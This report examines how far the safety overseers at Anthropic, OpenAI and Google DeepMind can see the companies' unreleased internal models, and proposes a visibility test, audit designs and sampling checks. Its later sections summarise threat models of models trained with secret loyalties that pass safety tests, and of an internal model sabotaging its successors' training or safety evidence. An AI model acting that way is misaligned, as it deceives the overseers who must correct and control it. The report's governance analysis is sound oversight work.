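# Oversight roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and how much they can see of internal models

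## What these oversight roles are and what full visibility would require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of large AI models, each have at least one oversight role. This is an office or committee, inside the company or on its board, whose job is to check decisions about the safety of the company's models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council. Each company also publishes a safety framework, which is its policy on severe risks such as AI help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

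An overseer can only check the models it knows about, and an AI company has many more models than it sells. How much an overseer learns about the unsold models depends partly on its position in the company.

### The three offices

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), "a designated member of staff", responsible for putting the policy into practice. The RSO and the chief executive together approve the company's Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. They then send each report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that has powers over the board. The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, who manages them or who can dismiss them. If a staff complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member.

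OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of directors. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year to make recommendations to the board. One of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the committee's remit covers both bodies, and the Foundation can replace the Group's directors at any time. The committee therefore formally sits above the business,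 but the two boards are largely the same people. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also took a seat on the Group's board, including Altman. Kolter attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee, and he is also only an observer on the Group's board.

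Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is made up of insiders. As of March 2026, its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The World Economic Forum's profile *Lila Ibrahim* lists her responsibilities as operations, policy, communications, staffing, and governance and ethics. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams doing the work. The RSC is separate from the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses risks from highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. A third body, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases (Google, 2026).

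The management above the RSC changed in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead it and report to Pichai. Neither man's message mentions the council. Later that month, Google was also reported to be moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and policy work. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that some staff feared the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. King, one of the council's two chairs, had a title in March that tied her to responsibility work, so the move may have changed whom she reports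 to.

### What a company holds besides its product

Here, "internal model" means any model that a company has but has not released. Most fall into four overlapping kinds.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault or compare stages. Each checkpoint is a model that somebody can load and run. A run that saved one a day for three months would leave about ninety, some from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Checkpoints can contain evidence of how a model came to behave as it does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026, it listed checkpoints among the material they could receive.

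An AI company may have stronger models than the public does, because it has a new model for some time before selling it and may never sell it. When OpenAI announced its safety committee in May 2024, it also disclosed that it had begun training its next frontier model. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, carries risks that a product launch does not. The main one, according to Anthropic, is that a model used heavily inside an AI company could have the opportunity to tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's framework now requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, for large internal rollouts of models above certain capability levels.

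To find out what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safety training, testers need a version that does not refuse requests. That version is more dangerous than the product if a thief or malicious employee gets hold of it. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable systems account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and for the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission.

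**Models inside a small project.** Companies protect valuable secrets, such as new training methods, through compartmentalization, which limits sensitive information to the staff who need it for their work. In 2024, OpenAI was extending its "internal information segmentation" as a security measure. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, partly because the company was growing. The rest still get a version with minimal redactions. Rules like these make theft harder, but they also leave fewer people who could tell an overseer that a model exists.

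A model inventory would cover all four kinds. This is a complete and current list of the models a company holds, who can use each one, and for what. A single entry can represent all the checkpoints from a training run, provided it records where the copies are and who can load them. A variant that behaves differently from its parent needs its own entry. These variants are harder to keep track of because a small team can produce one quickly by training an existing model a little further.

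Risk Reports and safety cases analyse models that somebody has already picked out as important, so neither serves as an inventory. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, one of its four outside evaluators, which is to receive "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". An evaluator can learn a great deal from such a selection without knowing what was left out.

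### Mandate, access and independence

An overseer's mandate is what it must check and what it may decide about those matters. Its information access is what it is given and what it can get without asking the people it oversees. It is independent to the extent that those people cannot choose, reward or remove it.

A person or committee can have a mandate to oversee models without having access to them, or the reverse. In 2024 OpenAI gave the SSC, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That authority applies to models intended for public release, and does not by its terms stop staff from using a model that nobody plans to release. Even an overseer with authority over every model in the company cannot stop one it has never heard of. An engineer who runs the storage systems, by contrast, may be able to see every model but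 have no right to stop any.

An overseer's independence depends on who appointed them, whether they could be removed for an unwelcome decision and by whom, what pay or shares they receive, and whom they report to day to day. Pay and shares matter because an overseer who gains financially when a model is released has a reason to allow the release.

An office can do well on some of these and badly on others. Kolter does not sit on the Group's board, which separates him from the directors who run the business. But he does sit on the board of the Foundation, which held 26% of the Group at the restructuring, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation therefore gains when the business does, though Kolter himself may not. As of March 2026, the RSC's chairs were part of the management whose projects the council reviews.

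Anthropic has a demanding written standard of independence for outside firms that review its Risk Reports. Neither the firm, the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in the firm may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff are also disqualifying. No employee could meet that standard, including the RSO. However, the RSO works inside the company every day and may hear of things that an outside director would learn of months later, if at all.

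### The six-question test

An overseer with full visibility would know about every internal model, its use and its test results in time to act, and could check that nothing was missing. The test below, devised for this report, breaks this into six questions. None of the companies has agreed to it.

1. **Does the overseer know that the model exists?** A right to ask about any model is of little use for a model whose existence the overseer does not suspect.

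2. **Does the overseer know who uses it, and for what?** The same model presents one risk when it answers questions in a chat window and another when it runs unattended with access to the code that trains its successor.

3. **Does the overseer see the evidence itself, or a briefing on it?** Evidence here means test results, records of what the model did, and the testers' own write-ups. OpenAI undertook in 2024 that "company leadership" would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. It also promised regular reports on technical assessments and contact with the safety teams, which is better, because whoever prepares a briefing decides what to leave out.

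4. **Does it arrive in time to act?** One document can be early for one reader and late for another. Anthropic's RSO sees a Risk Report before approving it. The board and the Trust ordinarily receive it after the approval.

5. **Can the overseer check that the list is complete?** This takes a second source that the authors of the list do not control, such as storage records, computing bills or access logs. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development work, and logs of that kind could serve the purpose if the overseer could search them. It presents this as a measure for the point when AI can automate research, so the plan alone is no evidence that such logs exist today.

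6. **Can management withhold anything?** Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter has "full observation rights" at meetings of the Group's board and access to the information that board gets about AI safety decisions, under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. As described, the right reaches as far as the board's own papers. If management told the Group's board nothing about a model, Kolter would not learn of it by this route.

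The question about completeness matters most because the answer to the question about existence depends on it. An overseer who can't check whether the list is complete can honestly claim to know only about the models that someone has mentioned.

A published rule gives only a provisional answer to any of the six questions, because it records what a company has undertaken to do, and showing what the company does in practice takes separate evidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers, including OpenAI, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An oversight committee can be judged by the same standard.

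### An invented case

Suppose a company has three models. Model A is on sale to the public. Model B is its stronger, unreleased successor, which 300 staff use for programming and research. Model C is a copy of B without the refusals. Twelve people use it under need-to-know rules to measure how much B could help an attacker.

An overseer who learns of models only when a launch approaches would know about A. A rule covering large internal rollouts would probably include B too, though the company would have to decide whether 300 people count as large. C meets neither threshold, though it is arguably the most dangerous of the three.

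The overseer may even have read C's test results, which could appear in the safety case for B as a line on what the model can do with its refusals removed. That line need not reveal that C still exists after the tests or that two of the twelve have begun to use it for something else. If the overseer asks the head of research for a list of models and receives only A and B, the omission could be honest. The head of research may think of C as a test setting of B, and only the storage records would show a separate model with its own list of users. The twelve could correct the list, but the need-to-know rules forbid them to discuss C with anyone outside the project, including the overseer unless the rules make an exception.

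## Arguments for and against giving one office sight of every model

In the invented case, twelve people knew that Model C still existed, but the overseer did not. How much that matters depends on what the twelve could do with the model. The writers who think it matters most have much stronger systems than Model C in mind.

### Secret use

Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out the plan, and any of them can refuse, resign or go to a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI would weaken this check because it could do their work. Two of the paper's scenarios start inside an AI company. In one, the company's leaders train models with secret loyalties, which pass safety tests and behave normally while serving the leaders' hidden aims. In the other, a few senior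 people have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use them to build up power.

Secrecy helps people who plot to misuse a model or to give it a secret loyalty. Staff cannot object to the use of a model they have never heard of, and no one outside the plot can test it for such a loyalty.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the hidden model is much stronger than what everyone else has, that a handful of people can run it unnoticed, and that somebody who learned of it would be willing and able to object. The last assumption may fail if the overseer owes the job to the chief executive, since such an overseer might keep the secret. A milder version of the argument does not involve a coup. If managers let an unreleased model rewrite its own training code without safeguards, colleagues who knew about it might well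 object.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several stakeholders. Sharing a system goes further than disclosing it, because people with access can use it to defend themselves. None of these measures requires a single office that sees everything, and the advice to share systems suggests having several offices instead.

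*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, starts from the fact that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside has them. A few months earlier, the evaluation group METR had made a related complaint in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It said that many safety frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the time, concentrated on testing before public release, much as a car maker crash-tests a car before selling it. That approach works for products whose main risk falls on the customer, but a thief or a malicious employee can do harm with a model that hasn't been released.

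Stix and colleagues propose a team inside the company to manage internal deployment, and an independent board to decide which internal uses may go ahead. Access would be tiered on a need-to-know basis. The company would disclose information to cleared staff and to government, but little to the public. Model C could keep its twelve users, but the board would have to know about the model and approve its uses. This comes closer to full visibility than sharing the strongest systems does, since a company could share Model B widely and never mention Model C. But the board would still depend on the internal team to report every use, and the team could leave some out.

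### The missing auditor

Large companies in other industries have long had a version of this problem, and they usually handle it with the Three Lines Model, formerly called the three lines of defence. The first line is the operating staff, who make and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second is the risk function, which gives them expert help, monitors them and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in operations, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applied this framework to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

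In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for internal auditors in particular. Outside directors work part-time and rely on the company's executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. Appointing a chief risk officer does not solve this, because that officer is also an executive. When the risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

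Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI company could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only complies formally. They could also receive complaints from staff. An engineer who feared retaliation from a research lead could report to someone outside that lead's chain of command, and the information would stay inside the company. For the twelve users of Model C, who may not discuss it with anyone outside the project, telling an auditor could be the only lawful way to correct the list.

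Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in good auditors, and none of the studies concerned hidden AI models. The nearest example in AI is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them, but Schuett says it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed.

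Of the three oversight roles, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer most resembles the risk function. The officer puts the safety policy into practice and approves the Risk Reports with the chief executive, so an officer who audited those reports would be checking his or her own work. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also belongs mostly with the risk function, because it reviews projects and advises the teams that run them. In March 2026 the chief operating officer was one of its chairs, which tied it to the operating staff as well. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits none of the lines. It is part of a board, so it is the kind of body that internal auditors report to, and it depends on executives in the way Schuett describes.

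None of the three is an internal audit function. When Schuett revised his article in 2024, he found no sign of one at any leading AI developer, though he relied on public information and noted that companies might have undisclosed structures. Google is a less clear case because it belongs to a listed company, and most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model. But a department that audits a group's accounts may never have looked at its AI models.

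Hiring auditors would not by itself reveal Model C. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), auditors first draw up an "audit universe", an inventory of everything they could examine in the organisation, and then spend their time where they judge the remaining risk to be highest. The entries are mostly processes and systems, such as incident response or the testing of dangerous capabilities, so the inventory need not name any model. In the paper's illustrative risk register, misuse of an unreleased model by insiders scores 8 and theft of a model by a state scores 15. Auditors with a register like that would examine theft first, and might take a year or more to get to how staff use models internally.

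### Objections

**The overseer becomes a target.** Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI company, that could include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and a spy who recruited one auditor could get everything that auditor can access.

Gomez and colleagues reply that access can be partial. General auditors could read policies and personnel records on ordinary office systems. Technical specialists could examine weights and test logs in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network, no way to export data, and the clipboard and screen capture switched off. The company would log everything they did there. It could also limit how long they had access and how many queries they ran, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of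 two of its models.

An overseer rarely needs to hold model weights, but the inventory itself is also a security risk. A complete list of a company's secret models, with their locations and users, would help a thief decide what to steal. The same facts already exist in scattered storage and access records, but a single document is easier to steal. The list therefore needs strong protection, even if nobody can run a model from it.

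Giving one office sight of every model adds people who could leak sensitive information. Test results may describe how a model could help someone make a weapon, and a training method may be very valuable to a rival. However, an inventory entry can record that a model exists, that it no longer refuses requests and that twelve people use it, without giving the method or the results. The added risk also depends on how many people already know. Anthropic promises its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so three more readers would hardly change the risk. Adding three people to a project of twelve increases the number who know by a quarter, which is a stronger reason to give those three only the inventory entry.

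**The overseer can be captured, or become too powerful.** Capture means that the people under review gain influence over the reviewer. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and he recommends outside reviewers as a complement. Gomez and colleagues add that anyone who moves from a safety team into audit should wait before auditing controls they helped design. They favour having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. These measures don't guarantee independence, but managers would have to influence more people.

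The concern about secret use also applies to the office itself. If it could see every model, run any of them and keep its own activity private, it would be the kind of small group that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. An overseer needs to know what the models are and who uses them, but does not need to be able to run them. Someone outside the office should also be able to read the logs of what it looks at.

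A company might meet a duty of full disclosure by sending its overseer thousands of pages, more than anyone could read. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which can set in when a board receives separate reports from compliance staff, auditors and outside reviewers who have not coordinated their work. He recommends shared terms and combined reports. For a model inventory, a short list of exceptions would be more useful than a long report. It would include models that appeared since last month, models whose users have changed, and files in storage that match no entry. Software could produce much of this list continuously, but Gomez and colleagues point out that such software needs checking too. Whoever decides what counts as an exception would also partly control what the overseer notices.

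Capture is the hardest of these objections to answer. The others are mainly about how much detail an overseer receives, which a company can adjust, but redesigning the files will not make a reluctant overseer speak up.

### Three designs and a sampling test

The simplest design gives one office the full list of models, their users and their test results, but not the model weights. This addresses most of the security objection, but the people who compile the list can omit a model.

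A company could instead divide access among several overseers. One might see computing records, another test results and a third the approvals for internal use. A single compromised overseer could then not reveal everything, and no single office would gain much power. But the overseers could miss a hidden model because each would see only part of the evidence. In the invented case, the overseer reading test results would see a line about Model B with its refusals removed, while the one reading computing records would see twelve people running an unfamiliar file. They would discover Model C only if they compared what they had seen, so this design needs a rule requiring them to share their findings.

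The remaining option is to check a random sample. Suppose a company has 100 models and its inventory lists 95 of them. An auditor takes storage or computing records that cover all 100, draws 20 models at random and looks each one up in the inventory. The draw misses all five unlisted models only if every one of them is among the 80 that the auditor did not pick. The chance of that is 80/100 for the first, 79/99 for the next, and so on:

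80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

If five models are missing from the list, an auditor who checks a random fifth of all models has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of them. If the same five stay off the list and the auditor draws a new sample every quarter, the chance rises to about 99% over a year.

An auditor who sampled models from the inventory would not find any of the five missing ones, even after checking all 95 entries. Such a check can show whether the listed models exist and are described accurately, but not whether the list is complete.

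Sampling is much better at catching careless record-keeping than one deliberately hidden model. If only one model in 100 is missing, a random draw of 20 has a 20% chance of finding it, and four quarterly draws have about a 59% chance. If software can compare the two sets of records, the auditor should match them in full and reserve sampling for slower checks, such as running a model to see whether it behaves as its entry describes.

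All these figures hold only if the second set of records is complete and the people hiding a model do not control it. Gomez and colleagues say auditors need technical access to verify, among other things, that logs are complete. If the twelve users of Model C ran it on machines whose records their own team kept, they could leave it out of both lists, and the auditor would find no mismatch.

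## Anthropic's written rules for the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's published policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) a large say in what the company does with the models it has assessed. However, it does not guarantee the officer the independent records that an auditor would need to find a hidden model.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

The post dates from September 2023, when Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, held the post for the first year. In October 2024, Anthropic announced version 2.0 of the policy, which widened the officer's duties, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over.

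Anthropic also reviewed that first year and admitted some lapses, which it lists in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. These lapses were all in planned tests, and a review like this would not reveal a model that nobody had planned to test.

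Until 2026 the officer had a fairly firm rule to enforce. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to do alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its rivals with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Outside those situations, an officer who wants to stop a model has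 to argue that its benefits do not justify its risks, because a missing safeguard is no longer enough reason by itself.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomed the new Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also preferred honesty about Anthropic's constraints to commitments the company would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes, so the policy depends entirely on trust. But he counted the veto points among the few parts that matter, and listed their holders as "CSO, CEO, board and LTBT".

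In that list, Mowshowitz wrote CSO, for chief science officer, where the policy has the RSO. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he was probably still the RSO in February 2026. Neither the current policy nor Anthropic's history of it names the RSO, so a later change would not appear in either.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, appears to be current. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, including any to the RSO's own role, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

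### Six duties and no right of access

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists six duties for the RSO, with the same wording as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

1. proposing updates to the policy as needed
2. approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
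4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
5. receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
6. making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

The officer's power to refuse comes from the duty to approve relevant decisions, but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant. Approval also rests on a risk assessment, so the officer may never review a model that nobody has assessed.

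Reviewing contracts gives the officer a source of information outside the research teams. If Anthropic agreed to let a large partner use an unreleased model, the officer would learn from the contract that the model existed. Contract review does not help the officer learn about models that Anthropic never shares outside the company.

The list does not give the officer the right to search storage or computing records, inspect a model or question staff. It also does not require anyone to tell the officer about a new model. By contrast, Anthropic promises in writing to give the Trust regular briefings and outside reviewers almost unredacted Risk Reports.

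An RSO could argue that a right of access follows from the existing duties, because nobody can oversee a policy without knowing what it applies to. The officer could also use the power of interpretation to rule that deploying any new model internally is a "relevant" decision. The list of duties is open-ended, so Anthropic may already grant wide access through internal rules. But an officer who relied on the published text would first have to win the argument for access, possibly against a research team that wanted to keep its project secret.

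### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then comment on weaknesses and gaps. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would do this. In version 3.4, it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which it may use to improve the report. The commenters may still be independent of the drafters, but the rule no longer requires it.

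When the chief executive and the RSO approve a report, they also decide whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the LTBT then receive the report with the internal comments, so directors can see which objections the chief executive and the RSO overruled.

Anthropic does not say what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve a plan, which would let the RSO block it by refusing. The policy does not specify who can dismiss the RSO, so it is unclear how safely the RSO could refuse.

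A decision to go ahead needs explicit approval from both the board and the Trust only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers already pose similar risks. For example, a new model might give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but a competitor might already sell a model that gives the same help. The new model would then add little danger, even though the total danger is high. Requiring both approvals makes sense because a company could use this argument to release almost anything once one competitor was reckless enough.

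The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. If this is a question of interpretation, the RSO decides it, and would therefore determine whether a decision the RSO made jointly with the chief executive needs anyone else's consent. The board and the Trust could still object when they received the report, but the plan might already be under way.

### Which internal models a Risk Report must cover

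A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly deployed model. It has to cover an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose certain risks and that these significantly exceed the risks of models in an earlier Risk Report.

Only two kinds of risk count for this purpose. One is high-stakes misalignment, where an AI system with access to sensitive assets could sabotage the company's work and make a later catastrophe more likely. The other is automated research and development, where AI does the work of large research teams or greatly speeds it up. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope.

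Whether the report covers other internal models depends on the determination, which the policy attributes only to "we". In practice, the specialists who draft the report probably make it. The chief executive and the RSO could send back a draft that left out a model they knew about.

These judgements are hard even for a well-studied model. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. The judgement would be less certain for a variant that a small team had tested for a week.

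The scope has also changed since version 3.0, which compared internal models with Anthropic's public ones and counted any of the severe risks in the policy, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 compares them with models in earlier Risk Reports, which can include internal ones, so after a report has covered one powerful internal model, Anthropic can leave out another that is about as risky. An internal model's ability to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, however great, is also no longer enough on its own to bring it into the report.

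One argument for leaving weapons out is that few people can use an internal model. When Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that its main worry about weapons involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. The argument is weaker for a model that a hostile state might steal, since the danger could come from that one user.

The deadlines also leave gaps. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, if it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks, of the same two kinds, than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. If staff begin using a model on 1 January and Anthropic makes that determination on 15 February, the analysis is due by 17 March, 75 days after deployment. If Anthropic makes the determination on 1 June, the analysis is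 due by 1 July, 181 days after deployment.

The policy sets no time limit for making the determination. If staff use a model for a month and withdraw it before anyone has judged its risks, the 30-day period may never start. The next report also wouldn't have to cover the model unless it was still in use on the coverage date.

These deadlines govern publication and do not show when the RSO learns of a model. In the example, Anthropic would meet the deadline whether the RSO approved the deployment in December or first heard of the model on 15 February. In each report, Anthropic must review its decisions since the last report to deploy in-scope internal models, explain how it made them, and consider whether they still seem reasonable. The policy does not require Anthropic to include the dates on which the RSO was told and gave approval, though these would let readers check the timing.

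### The 200 readers

Anthropic limited the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees partly because the company had grown. According to the changelog, another reason is that some information may be both "material to our risk assessment" and sensitive enough to need more compartmentalization.

That is a reasonable security argument, and Anthropic openly accepts that most of its staff may not see some of the facts behind its judgement of the risks.

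Anthropic relies on the 200 employees who have read the full report to object if the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. The policy does not specify who picks these employees. If most came from the teams that built the models, they would know the subject well, but few would bring an outside perspective. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version but makes no such promise about the version for staff, so an employee outside the 200 might not know that a passage was missing.

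### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with arrangements designed to insulate them from financial interest in the company. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In January 2026 the Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

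The Trust's main power is over the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the Trust to choose one of five directors at first and three in time. The company's charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain important board actions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not give it power to dismiss the RSO.

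Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, allowed the Trust to ask for an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, where before it only had to consult the Trust. It must also brief the Trust regularly on matters related to the Risk Reports, including model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. The Trust could learn about a model from a training briefing months before any report, if whoever prepared the briefing mentioned the model.

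The power to request a review is useful because reviews may not become compulsory for a long time. Anthropic must arrange one only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large enough part of the cause that further acceleration seems likely.

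Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, by the company's measure of "effective scaleup", twice the pace means two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI doing so much of the research. A company could therefore rely heavily on unreleased models for its research and remain below this threshold for a long time. The Trust does not have to wait for the threshold to be crossed. Even so, a reviewer normally gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it.

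Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

### Complaints and the annual review

Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own name, and can choose who receives the report. The choices include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, which should suit someone who has noticed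 an unfamiliar model and does not want to accuse anyone.

The recipients of any complaint about the RSO must include a board member. That member could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who makes the most important decisions jointly with the RSO, or his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. The rule does not reserve such complaints for an independent director or the Trust, a gap Anthropic could close by changing a few words.

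About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The firm might confirm that the chief executive and the RSO approved each report and that each report reached the board and at least 200 employees. Since the policy does not require a model inventory, the lack of one would not count as a breach.

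### A co-founder as overseer

If Kaplan still holds the post, the RSO is an executive, a co-founder and a very large shareholder. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the amended prospectus, reports that he held 242,351,170 Class A shares on 30 September 2026, counting certain stock options. Amodei held about 1% more shares than Kaplan. If the share price fell by one dollar because Anthropic delayed a model, Kaplan would lose roughly $242 million on paper.

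Kaplan also helps choose some of the directors who would hear about his failures. Under the structure in the S-1, Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC casts those votes.

Seniority helps an overseer. A research lead who might ignore a compliance manager would find it much harder to refuse a co-founder. Kaplan does not need his salary, and he can probably disagree with Amodei without ruining his career. As chief science officer, he is likely to hear about new models through his ordinary work, in time to ask questions, and he can understand the answers, whereas a fully independent outsider might need a year to learn what to ask.

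But the same job means he may review research he directed or encouraged. In Schuett's terms, he would be part of both the operating staff and the risk function. The two people whose approval counts have nearly equal shareholdings and have worked together since they founded the company in 2021, so they are likely to share blind spots as well as interests. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls to stop insiders, including a company's chief executive, from getting round the company's rules on AI use. At Anthropic, the officer in charge of the safety policy makes the main decisions jointly with the chief executive.

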